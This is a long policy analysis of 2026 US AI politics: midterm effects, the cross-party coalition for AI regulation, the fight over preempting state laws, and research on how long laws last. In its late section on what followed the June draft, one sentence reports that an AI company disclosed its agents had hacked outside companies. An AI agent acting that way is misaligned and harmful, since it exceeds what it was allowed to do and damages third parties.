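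Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress on AI policy and found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were "boosters" of AI. This proves little unless we know what share of all House Republicans were boosters. If 85% were, we would expect about 13 of 15 losers to be boosters even if voters didn't care about AI policy.

*The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists other reasons for Democrats to win: high prices, the war in Iran and its effect on gas prices, and the usual midterm swing against the president's party. Garofalo, who works for a group that campaigns against corporate power, still thinks the data center revolt was an early sign of the result.

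Two findings support the skeptics. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data center in their community but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that the issue was a poor way to stand out because candidates of both parties had turned against data centers. There is some evidence for this. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) described ads featuring data centers from both parties in August, and Governor Greg Abbott of Texas grew more skeptical of data centers before he lost. Candidates who were already behind may also have been more willing to try a new message.

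A better test would compare counties that have a disputed data center project with similar counties that don't. If data centers changed how people voted, the swing toward Democrats since 2024 should be larger in the counties with a disputed project. Interviewing the same voters before and after the campaign would also help, because they would not have to explain their own votes from memory.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

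The most expensive fight over AI took place in a Democratic primary in June, so a wave against Republicans could not have affected the result. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of frontier models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Together, these sums were almost a third of what AI super PACs spent in the election cycle. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

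The industry defeated the candidate it most wanted to stop, even though the other side spent nearly twice as much. But his rival Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters who cared only about AI regulation could have chosen either man. The result therefore provides almost no evidence of whether voters wanted regulation. It does suggest that $15 million and a record on AI safety are not enough to win when a rival offers something similar.

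Legislators may still learn from the race that writing an AI law can attract $8 million in hostile spending, which could make some reluctant to sponsor a bill even if most of their voters would like it. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the midterms and says it will be back in 2028, so it can repeat the threat. But shortly before the election, Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to a backlash in both parties, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

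### Is a party divide opening?

Support that both parties share is harder to reverse at the next election. The AI Policy Institute's full results show at least five partisan gaps wider than 11 points, although its summary calls partisan differences "negligible" and gives 11 points, on limiting exports of AI technology, as the widest. Among Democrats, 73% preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no rules, compared with 56% of Republicans, a gap of 17 points. The gap was 15 points on refusing a local data center even when the alternative had safeguards. Both gaps exceed the roughly ten points needed to make chance an unlikely explanation in a sample with about 350 people from each party.

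The parties were close on standards, which 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose over no rules. They divide in this poll mostly over whether to halt development, and later polls suggest the same. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a CNBC poll in which about 55% of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% wanted a pause. Lawmakers show a similar divide. On Newsweek's scale from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster), the parties in Congress had similar average scores on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97.

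President Trump is perhaps the only national politician who praises data centers, according to Reason, but he has not yet persuaded his own supporters to want one nearby. In the CNBC poll, 40% of MAGA supporters opposed a data center within ten miles of their home and 29% supported one. Opposition was higher among Democrats, with 80% opposed and 4% in favor.

People's answers also depend on who is in government. When the AI Policy Institute asked about safety testing that the federal government was already doing with AI companies, 65% of Republicans supported it, compared with 56% of Democrats. Some Republicans may have been judging Trump's government as well as the policy, as Democrats probably were in the Annenberg survey.

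Pollsters have to repeat the same question over time to show whether the parties are moving apart, and there is one good example. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who are extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in a year. Democrats drove much of the increase, so a divide does seem to be opening on that subject. Navigator, which has been asking about the amount of regulation since December 2025, found a 13-point gap between the parties this October. How that gap changes over the next few years will matter more than its present size.

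Ordinary polls are too small to detect a change in the gap between the parties unless it is very large. A change in the gap depends on four percentages, one for each party in each of two polls, and each has its own sampling error. If both polls are random samples with *m* people from each party, the 95% margin on the change is about 1.96 / √*m*. A typical poll of 1,000 has about 350 people from each party, so the gap would have to widen by more than ten points before we could be confident that it had widened at all. With 2,000 from each party, a change of about 4.5 points would be enough.

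Surveys should ask separately about mandatory standards, a halt to development and local data centers, since the parties could divide on one and agree on another. They should also interview the same people each time, because if Republicans who are worried about AI stop calling themselves Republicans, the gap between the parties will widen even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Some questions should not mention the government. If a Democrat becomes president and the party gap on whether "the government" has done too little shrinks or reverses, while the gap on mandatory standards stays small, the first gap was mainly about who was in charge.

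## What happens when the allies must choose

Organizations that want a law have to agree on a bill, which poll respondents never have to do. A teachers' union and a group that fears human extinction can both call for AI regulation for years without learning whether they would accept the same text. Two theories of alliances predict different outcomes when such groups find out.

### Agreeing without the same reasons

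The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why, and that this is often a strength. For example, people may support a law protecting endangered species because they believe they have duties to nature, because they want stable ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure species will yield a medicine. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement, because nobody has worked out every step from a general theory to the result.

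People can also agree on an abstract principle but disagree about cases, as those who condemn murder do about abortion. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) is more interested in agreement on particular outcomes, which he considers a source of social stability. Someone who loses a narrow decision doesn't have to renounce their deepest beliefs and may win the next one. In a healthy legal system, he says, people who disagree about an abstraction move to something more specific.

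He accepts that such agreements can be unjust. He was also writing mainly about judges, who have to decide the cases in front of them, whereas political allies can walk away.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to the supposed gulf in AI policy between researchers who worry about near-term effects and those who worry about the long term. They proposed that both groups work for shared policies without first settling whose concern matters more. For instance, outside auditors could check a model both for bias and for an ability to evade its developer. Stix and Maas warned that such an agreement could be brittle, and that vague principles might only hide the disagreement.

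The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a less healthy kind of alliance in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023). Between 2008 and 2018 he asked about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". He lists 17 different answers, from the ability to examine one's own thoughts to a sense of where one's limbs are. Most of the people he asked considered consciousness valuable, and more than 80% seemed surprised to hear what others meant by it. Critch took few notes and reported the answers from memory, so his numbers are rough.

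Critch calls a group that forms around such a word a conflationary alliance. The alliance grows because each extra meaning brings in people who value it. It also tends to resist a clear definition, which would split it into factions. Critch suggests that "safety" may be another such word but doesn't argue for this.

A specific bill should show whether Sunstein's or Critch's theory fits the supporters of AI regulation. If Sunstein's does, they will back the same measure for their own reasons, and precise wording won't surprise them. If Critch's does, they will learn from the wording that they never wanted the same thing. Neither theory does much to explain allies who understand each other perfectly well but disagree about what to give up.

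### The vote of 99 to 1

The alliance's first test came in 2025, with a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Its supporters had put the moratorium in President Trump's budget bill so quietly that most of the opposition began only after the House had passed the bill. Republicans had enough votes to pass the budget in the Senate without Democrats, so the moratorium could fail only if some Republicans rebelled, as Senators Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson did.

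The opponents gave Woolf and others quite different reasons:

- Angela Paxton, the Texas state senator, had just helped pass a law to protect children from AI. She feared that the moratorium would undo it, and her legislature would not meet again for two years.
- Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. She had voted for the bill in the House without knowing that the moratorium was in it.
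- Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas, and 16 other Republican governors endorsed Trump's goal of American dominance in AI but wanted to keep their power to protect their citizens.
- Steve Bannon objected to leaving "tech bros" without regulation for a decade.
- Union leaders wanted to keep state protections for workers, and AI safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate frontier models while Congress did nothing.

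Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws. The compromise collapsed after Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office. Around one in the morning, the moratorium's supporters realized they didn't have the votes. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell then proposed removing the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1.

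The margin overstates the opposition, because senators who know they have lost have little reason to defend an unpopular measure on the record. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium. But the alliance fits Sunstein's theory closely, because its members all knew what the moratorium would do and opposed it for their own reasons.

It was also the easiest kind of test, because none of the allies had to give up anything for the others. Removing the moratorium let Paxton keep her law and the governors keep their powers, and it left unions and safety groups free to lobby any state they liked. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said it was easy for the new coalition to agree on "what we don't want", but she thought it would be harder to say what they did want.

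### The New Orleans meeting and its declaration

The Future of Life Institute tried to answer that question at a meeting in New Orleans on January 26 to 28, 2026. About 90 people came, and none of them knew who else had been invited until they walked into the room, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). Church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives.

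The result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, came out on March 4. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists early supporters as different as Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders also joined. By December, 908 individuals and 313 organizations had signed. A spokesman for the institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing".

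The declaration contains 33 principles under five headings, and some are specific. Companies would have to test chatbots for their effect on suicidal thoughts before releasing them, as drug companies test drugs. Executives could face criminal penalties for AI systems that cause catastrophic harm, or for prohibited systems aimed at children. The declaration also repeats the conditional ban in the Statement on Superintelligence. Critch's theory therefore doesn't fit the whole document, since demands such as criminal penalties are not vague aspirations.

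Other principles are more open to interpretation. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) says that humans must have the authority to understand and override AI systems, but not which humans. A safety researcher may be thinking of an engineer who can shut a model down. A union may be thinking of a nurse who can overrule an AI's diagnosis, and a parent of their own control over a child's chatbot. A chief executive who overrides his company's AI whenever it hurts profits would also satisfy the principle. "Human control" is close to the kind of term Critch described, one that helps hold an alliance together because its members mean different things by it.

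The declaration also doesn't rank its principles or name an agency to enforce them. It calls for companies to protect children and for people to have power over their personal data, but it leaves open whether companies may check every user's age. It doesn't mention preemption, even though many of the signers had united against it the summer before. It also doesn't mention data centers, which divide the unions.

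Vague language can still be useful if someone has the job of making it precise. Sunstein notes that Congress could often create regulatory agencies only because legislators agreed on words such as "feasible" and "reasonable" and let officials work out what those words required. Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) gives nobody that job. Its signers agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, and the institute alone signed the preamble.

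The AFL-CIO's technology institute published its own statement on the same day. It supported the spirit of the declaration and affirmed the five headings, then added eight demands, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and a role for workers in AI research. It also warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. None of the declaration's 33 principles mentions collective bargaining. The institute's statement counts against Critch's theory, because the institute knew that its priorities differed from those of other signers, said so in writing and stayed in the alliance.

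### Humans First and the politics of money

Humans First, an advocacy group that appeared at the end of February 2026, brings together people from the left and the MAGA right. Joe Allen left Bannon's podcast to help start it. Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump, directs its work with conservatives, and Alexander McCoy its work with the left. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk, incubated the group before it became independent.

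Humans First asks politicians to sign a pledge to refuse money from "Big AI". According to Spitfire News, the term covers 11 companies, including Palantir, OpenAI and Anthropic, and people who have invested more than $150 million in them. A socialist and a Trump voter can both support this clear demand. But Anthropic is the largest known source of money for the campaign for frontier safety rules. Super PACs don't give money to candidates, so candidates who sign could still benefit from a super PAC's advertisements, but they might have trouble explaining why they welcomed the help.

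The group was less open about age verification. At its Manhattan town hall, where the audience appeared to lean liberal, the organizers mentioned Florida's AI Bill of Rights only briefly and avoided the dispute over whether such laws would force adults to identify themselves. When Spitfire News asked Allen about the backlash to age verification laws, he dismissed it. Critch's theory predicts that the group will avoid questions that would divide its audience, but the organizers of any town hall might do the same.

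Some people who fear extinction from AI are also uncomfortable with their allies. Phil Hazelden, a programmer, attended a protest in Britain on February 28 that Pause AI organized with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. He thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and part of a general left-wing campaign against big technology companies. He wrote that he believed in working with people he disagreed with, but that the other group hadn't seemed to be cooperating with him (quoted in Understanding AI).

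Allies who protest together may still back rival candidates in a primary, since only one can win. In North Carolina's fourth congressional district, a super PAC led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who campaigns for AI safety, supported Representative Valerie Foushee. Sanders endorsed her challenger, Nida Allam. Foushee won narrowly in early March, the same week that the Future of Life Institute published its declaration. In San Francisco, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed safety bill SB 1047, faced a former chief of staff to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

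The two camps work together on AI, but in these races each still spends money or campaigns against the other's candidates. This doesn't prove that they want different AI laws. Sanders has many reasons to prefer a candidate, and most have nothing to do with AI.

### The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill

On March 25, Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on data center construction "until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation". The bill is meant to give every ally a reason to support it. People who oppose a local data center would get an immediate halt. Unions, child safety groups and people who fear catastrophe would get leverage, because companies could not build again until Congress passed a law, and each group could try to get its demands into that law.

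The plan postpones the choice between those demands and could make agreement harder later, because someone who mainly wants to keep data centers out would gain nothing by helping to negotiate the law that lets construction resume. Construction workers would lose work as soon as building stopped.

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, and one professional forecaster put the bill's chance of passing at "less than zero". Hawley said the proposal was getting at a "real concern", which falls short of an endorsement. Since the bill had no prospect of passing, groups could praise it without deciding what they would accept in exchange for ending the halt.

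### A real trade

The allies had to choose on June 4, 2026, when Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and two more members of each party published a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment. They offered federal safety rules for frontier models in return for overriding some state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the sponsors as arguing that AI policy could only be "built to last if it's written by both parties".

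The federal rules would have covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have had to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Licensed outside organizations would have checked their compliance twice a year. Developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident and 24 hours to report an imminent danger. Fines could have reached $1 million for each day a developer broke the rules.

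In exchange, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, although they could still have regulated how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the authority of the federal center overseeing the audits would also have ended after three years.

Leading safety groups rejected the draft at once. Carson, also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called preempting state laws a "generational mistake". His group had started running ads against preemption in Trahan's home state before she published the text. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed out that states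 had already done far more for children and consumers.

Few others defended the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor. NetChoice, a technology industry group, liked much of the draft but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any strict requirements on companies.

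### Was it a bad deal for safety?

Safety groups may have rejected the draft out of loyalty to their allies, or because they thought it was bad for safety. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works on catastrophic risk, makes a good case for the second explanation. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the draft's federal rules the best anyone had proposed, but concludes that the draft as written would have done more harm than good.

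He admires the rules because states can't easily run an audit system. Illinois, for example, requires audits of frontier developers, but the companies will pay their own auditors, and the law doesn't give the state explicit power to write detailed rules. Auditors may therefore compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could set standards for audits and revoke the licenses of auditors who ignored them.

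Bullock objects that the draft would have overridden too much state law. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody knows how courts would read it. Bullock expects judges to look at what a state law does in practice, regardless of its stated subject. The Supreme Court did this in a case about California, which could not regulate how slaughterhouses operate but banned the sale of meat from animals they had treated in ways it disapproved of. The court struck down the ban because it in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate.

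By the same reasoning, a state law about what a chatbot may say to a child might count as a law on AI development if a company could comply only by changing how it trains the model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, along with some California rules on automated decisions. It might also have overridden several states' chatbot laws. Child safety groups stood to lose these protections under a bill with no child safety provisions of its own.

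Safety groups stood to lose future state laws. California, New York and Illinois had passed fairly modest rules on frontier models, and legislators might want much stronger ones by 2028 if the danger grew. Since states have found it far easier than Congress to pass AI laws, the draft could have locked in rules written for the models of 2026. Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe could reject it for that reason.

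Bullock thought that most of the safety community, along with child safety advocates, would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had overridden only the state laws on frontier models that it was replacing.

### Can the alliance bargain?

In *The Flood*, an essay published in July, Leicht argues that the coalition that defeated the moratorium on state AI laws is very good at stopping bills but "can't be reoriented easily" to pass one. Most of its members are unions, child safety groups and populists, who would never give up state laws in exchange for rules on frontier models. A safety group that accepted such a trade would lose the allies it needs for the next fight. Leicht worries that champions of AI safety will end up acting like labor unions.

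He cites ARI's ads against Trahan as evidence. The ads did not mention the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders, school shootings and civil rights violations, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a group whose only concern was catastrophe might have run the same ads. In the Seismic Foundation's research, messages about children did much better than messages about extinction.

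Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. He is more worried about what other politicians learned from the fight. A member of Congress who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with unions about jobs, or with privacy groups about data, now has reason to expect an ad campaign against them if they propose a compromise. Leicht wants more safety organizations with different political allies, so that one group can negotiate even when another refuses.

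Defenders of the present alliance can reply that AI safety groups have little bargaining power on their own. The safety groups' largest protest in the United States drew about 200 people. If Democrats lead on technology regulation, as many expect, they are unlikely to defy unions, child safety groups and public opinion for a narrow law on frontier models.

By Leicht's account, the groups also believed that waiting would bring better terms. State laws were spreading and voters were paying more attention to AI, so they expected Congress to have to offer more later. Whether waiting is a good bet depends on how likely a better law is and how soon it would come. Suppose a safety group values the existing state laws at 2 points, the June deal at 5 and a stronger federal law at 10. If it refuses the deal and nothing else passes, it keeps the 2 points. Refusing is worthwhile if the chance of the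 stronger law is above 37.5%, since 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 2 = 5.

If the stronger law arrives so late that it is worth only 6 points, the group would need a 75% chance of getting it. This puts safety groups in an awkward position, because the people who think catastrophe could be close have the most to lose by waiting. The example also assumes that accepting the deal would have turned it into law. If the June draft was going to fail whatever safety groups did, they lost very little by refusing it.

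### What waiting brought

The terms improved within seven weeks. On July 23, the same six members introduced the draft's frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill, says it would override only new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. That is close to the narrow exchange Bullock had recommended. Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, was among the groups that praised the bill (Capitol Releases).

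By December there were three major proposals in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Main federal rules |
|---|---|---|
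| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Published risk plans, outside audits, incident reports, fines |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | New laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models | Independent evaluation, incident reports, power to suspend a model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | None that are stronger | Evaluations and power to block a model, but no binding safety standards |
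| MONITOR Act | None that are stronger | Government approval before release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | None that are stronger | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for developers, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

So the groups were right that better offers would come. Leicht's claim that the alliance can't bargain also looks too strong, because refusing an offer is one way to bargain, and the sponsors narrowed the preemption that the alliance's members had attacked. But it isn't clear how much of the later improvement the refusal caused. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had hacked outside companies, the heads of the largest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September, and Democrats won more than 40 House seats in November. Any of these could have produced stronger bills even if safety groups had welcomed the June draft.

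But none of the proposals is law. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, including one with audit and reporting rules for developers of advanced AI, had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to start again. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. If it became law in mid-2027, they would start around the end of 2028, about two and a half years after safety groups rejected the June draft.

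The coalition still had no single demand. On September 15, Sanders and Bannon both attended a Future of Life Institute conference in Washington. Representative Greg Casar won loud applause for proposing to ban AI systems "too powerful for humans to control". But the short speeches by House members showed how divided Congress was over what to do. In *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, Janssen (2026) thought it unclear how the enthusiasm would lead to action.

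The December proposals ask the coalition's members to give up so little that they don't test whether the coalition can make a trade. A union or a child safety group can support the MONITOR Act, or ignore it, and keep every state law it has won. Because the proposals leave those laws in place, they offer little to companies that want protection from stricter state rules, or to the Republicans who agree with those companies. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. To reach 60, sponsors will probably have to offer some preemption again, and the allies will then have to decide whose state laws to give up.

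## Whether laws won by a mixed coalition last

Even after a bill wins 60 votes in the Senate and becomes law, a later Congress can repeal or amend it, an agency can delay writing the detailed rules, and an administration that dislikes it can cut the enforcers' budget. Policy durability means that a law stays in force, with its substance intact, after the conditions that produced it have changed.

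People who design and campaign for laws often neglect whether those laws will last. Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, complain that policy analysts usually consider politics only to judge whether a proposal can pass, and rarely ask whether it will build support later. An early essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested slowing AI by bringing together advocates of algorithmic fairness, anti-tech conservatives, organized labor and opponents of surveillance. A similar coalition now exists. The essay raised concerns about companies racing each other and about China, but did not discuss how such a coalition would keep a law it had won.

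### Fragile or strong?

If Congress passed a single law with safety tests for frontier models, layoff reports and chatbot rules for children, the coalition behind it might shrink. Parents might stop paying attention once companies kept children off the riskiest chatbots. Unions might drop out if the layoffs never came, or if they won what they wanted in contracts. The law's opponents would then have to defeat only the groups that remained, and they could draw a group away sooner by offering it a separate bill. The text would also be vague wherever the allies had disagreed. Officials and judges would settle those points years later, when companies would still be paying lawyers to take part but much of the coalition would no longer be involved.

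It is just as reasonable to think that a mixed coalition helps a law last. If fear of extinction were the only reason for testing AI models, a few years without alarming incidents might be enough to end the tests. But a mother whose son confides in a chatbot would still be worried after those years, and someone who distrusts billionaires would still distrust them even if there were full employment. Opponents of a law with four kinds of supporters have to answer four arguments, and bad news on any one subject can bring back people who had lost interest.

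A mixed coalition helps a law last if a few of its members could defend the law by themselves, but does little for a law that needs all of them. Suppose each of the four motives has a 30% chance of fading within ten years, independently of the others. A law that needs all four groups then has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of keeping enough support. The chance rises to 92% for a law that needs any two groups, and to 99% (1 − 0.3⁴) for a law that needs only one.

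This calculation's weak point is its assumption that the motives fade independently. Most Americans seem to have a general worry about AI, which could rise or fall as a whole. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion to change as people experience AI's effects. They compare it with opinion on nuclear energy, which has been very sensitive to perceived risk and prominent events. A series of AI-made medical treatments might calm all four worries at once. If the motives always faded together, the chance of losing all four would be 30%, the same as with only one motive.

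The argument that mixed motives make a law strong is more convincing for organizations than for the public, because organizations are more independent of each other than voters' worries are. A teachers' union and an AI safety group have different members, donors and reasons to exist, so good news about one subject would not necessarily cause both to close. Organizations also do most of the work of defending a law between elections.

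### What predicts amendment and repeal

Political scientists have studied how long US laws last, but not AI laws in particular. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) examined why Congress amends some significant laws soon after passing them and leaves others unchanged. They found that political conditions at the time of enactment helped predict amendment, particularly divided government (when no single party controls the presidency and both houses of Congress) and ideological disagreement between the House and Senate. Laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified coalitions, which could protect what they wanted from future change. Later political conditions, court decisions and features of the law itself also mattered.

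According to a summary of their follow-up project on Grantome, a database of research grants, laws last longer when they are less divisive and less complex. Laws that are both divisive and complex, or that pass under divided government, are more likely to end up in court.

These findings seem to favor the view that mixed coalitions make fragile laws, but Maltzman and Shipan measured diversity as differences between parties and between the two houses of Congress. They did not measure how many kinds of interest group supported a law, or why. If a united Democratic government passed an AI law that unions, parents and safety researchers all wanted for different reasons, they would count it as the work of a unified coalition.

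Their outcome measure also includes amendments that strengthen a law. A legislature that starts with modest reporting duties and adds audits two years later has changed the original bargain, but the law's supporters are unlikely to see that as a failure.

The findings about divisiveness and complexity have opposite implications for how long a mixed coalition's law will last. Bringing in more groups should make a law less divisive, because fewer people are left to oppose it, but it also tends to make the law more complex, because each group wants its own section. A short law that many groups can support for their own reasons, as in Sunstein's theory, would be less divisive without becoming much more complex.

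Any federal AI law passed in 2027 or 2028 will come from a divided government, because Democrats will control the House while Trump is president. Divided government is one condition that Maltzman and Shipan link to earlier amendment. Supporters may still prefer to pass a law then, but they should expect to defend its details soon afterwards.

Outright repeal follows a different pattern. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws*, Ragusa and Birkhead (2015) used survival analysis on major repeals from 1877 to 2012 to estimate how a law's chance of repeal depends on conditions at the time. Repeals were most likely when a majority party was ideologically united and had returned to power after a long time in the minority. For the Republicans who took both houses in 1995, for instance, the model predicted that an increase of one standard deviation in unity would raise the probability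 of repeal by 208%, so a 1% chance would become about 3.1%. When a party had controlled both houses for the previous decade, greater unity made no difference.

By this measure, federal AI rules would face little risk of early repeal. Republicans are divided over AI, and if they regained the House in 2028, they would have been in the minority there for only two years. Ragusa and Birkhead also found that Congress often repealed laws made for a war soon after the war ended. This gives some support to the claim that a law loses its defenders when its purpose seems to be over. A safety law that depended on memories of one frightening incident might lose its defenders in the same way.

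The way legislators make a law also affects how long it lasts. *The roots of legislative durability*, a University of Texas dissertation, tracked all 268,935 provisions of federal law that Congress passed between 1789 and 2012. Congress had deliberated at length on the most durable provisions and voted on them before the last moments of a session. These provisions had usually passed through several committees in each house and dealt with subjects Congress already had experience with. Bills with durable provisions tended to be open to amendment on the floor and to leave out unrelated matters.

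According to the dissertation, varied information and real compromise make laws last. This is consistent with Maltzman and Shipan's result if diversity in a coalition makes laws more durable when members work out their differences and less durable when they merely combine their demands. The dissertation's argument suggests that attaching AI rules to a budget bill in the last week of a session would be a poor way to make them permanent. But provisions that get long deliberation may also have more support to begin with, which could explain some of their durability.

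### Airlines and taxes

The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that whether a reform lasts depends less on the vote than on what happens to the affected groups afterwards. In his account, reforms last when they break up the arrangement of interests that supported the old policy and give people reasons to build on the new one. His cases include airline deregulation, which lasted, and tax reform, which largely did not.

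Before 1978, a federal agency called the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airline could fly which route and what it could charge. The Airline Deregulation Act removed these controls in stages, and the board closed at the end of 1984. Airlines reorganized their flights around hubs, new companies entered with lower fares, and several old ones went bankrupt. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* traces the changes in prices, networks, competition and service that followed. Airlines that had spent heavily on hubs had little reason to want their old routes back. Some of the companies most likely to want them back had disappeared, and the others could no longer petition the board.

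The Tax Reform Act of 1986 cut the top rate of personal income tax from 50% to 28% and ended many tax breaks to pay for the cut. It had wide support, and the Senate passed its first version 97 to 3. But the industries that had lost tax breaks remained, as did the congressional committees that could give them new ones. Most taxpayers who gained from a simpler tax code belonged to no group that would fight for it.

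Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, point out that George H. W. Bush pushed for new corporate loopholes after he was elected president in 1988. He had been vice president when the reform passed, so his election should have protected it. Congress also raised the top rate in 1990 and again in 1993, which undid the trade of low rates for few tax breaks. The federal tax code is still officially called the Internal Revenue Code of 1986, but much less of the reform's substance survives.

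Wide support at the start does not guarantee that a policy will last. The Senate's 97-to-3 vote for tax reform did not protect it, and the 99-to-1 vote against the moratorium on state AI laws may not protect those laws either, because each vote recorded only the position senators were willing to take that day.

Two cases can illustrate a theory but not prove it. Airline deregulation also ended a set of rules and closed the agency that ran them, whereas most AI proposals would create both. AI companies could then ask the regulator and Congress for exceptions every year, as industries did after the tax reform. To last as airline deregulation did, an AI law would have to change what companies and other groups invest in, so that many of them would lose money if it were repealed.

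### Laws that create their own supporters

Political scientists call the effect of a law on later politics "policy feedback." *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes how policies give groups new resources and incentives. Interest groups often form after a law passes, because the law gives them something to protect. Union veterans of the American Civil War organized to demand better pensions after Congress had begun to make them more generous. In Sweden, unions ran the unemployment insurance funds, which gave workers a personal reason to join and made the unions much stronger.

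A policy's design can also determine whether two groups remain allies. In the 1930s, Sweden's Social Democrats supported farm prices without limiting what farmers could produce. Small farmers liked this, which helped keep farmers and industrial workers allied. American farm policy in the same decade mobilized richer farmers, whose organization often worked with conservatives against the programs that urban workers wanted. Pierson takes this comparison from research by Margaret Weir and Theda Skocpol. It is probably the closest historical parallel to the AI coalition, because farmers and workers in both countries wanted help for different reasons, and only Sweden's policy gave them a reason to remain allies.

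Policy feedback can also strengthen a law's opponents. Pierson cites David Vogel's finding that US regulations of the late 1960s and early 1970s covered many industries at once, which made executives more aware of their common interests. The executives formed or revived organizations such as the Business Roundtable to oppose regulation. A rule for every employer that uses AI might unite businesses in the same way, but most have no reason to organize against a rule that covers only a few frontier developers.

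The timing of costs and benefits also matters. In 1988 Congress expanded Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, and charged them immediately, although many of the benefits would come later. The IBM Center for The Business of Government, describing Patashnik's work, says protests from the elderly led to repeal. The original Medicare program of 1965 had been easier to defend. Patashnik and Zelizer recount how President Lyndon Johnson got a leader of the American Medical Association, the doctors' organization, to promise in front of reporters that it would obey the new law. Johnson could risk pressing him in public because he expected older people to mobilize for benefits they would soon use.

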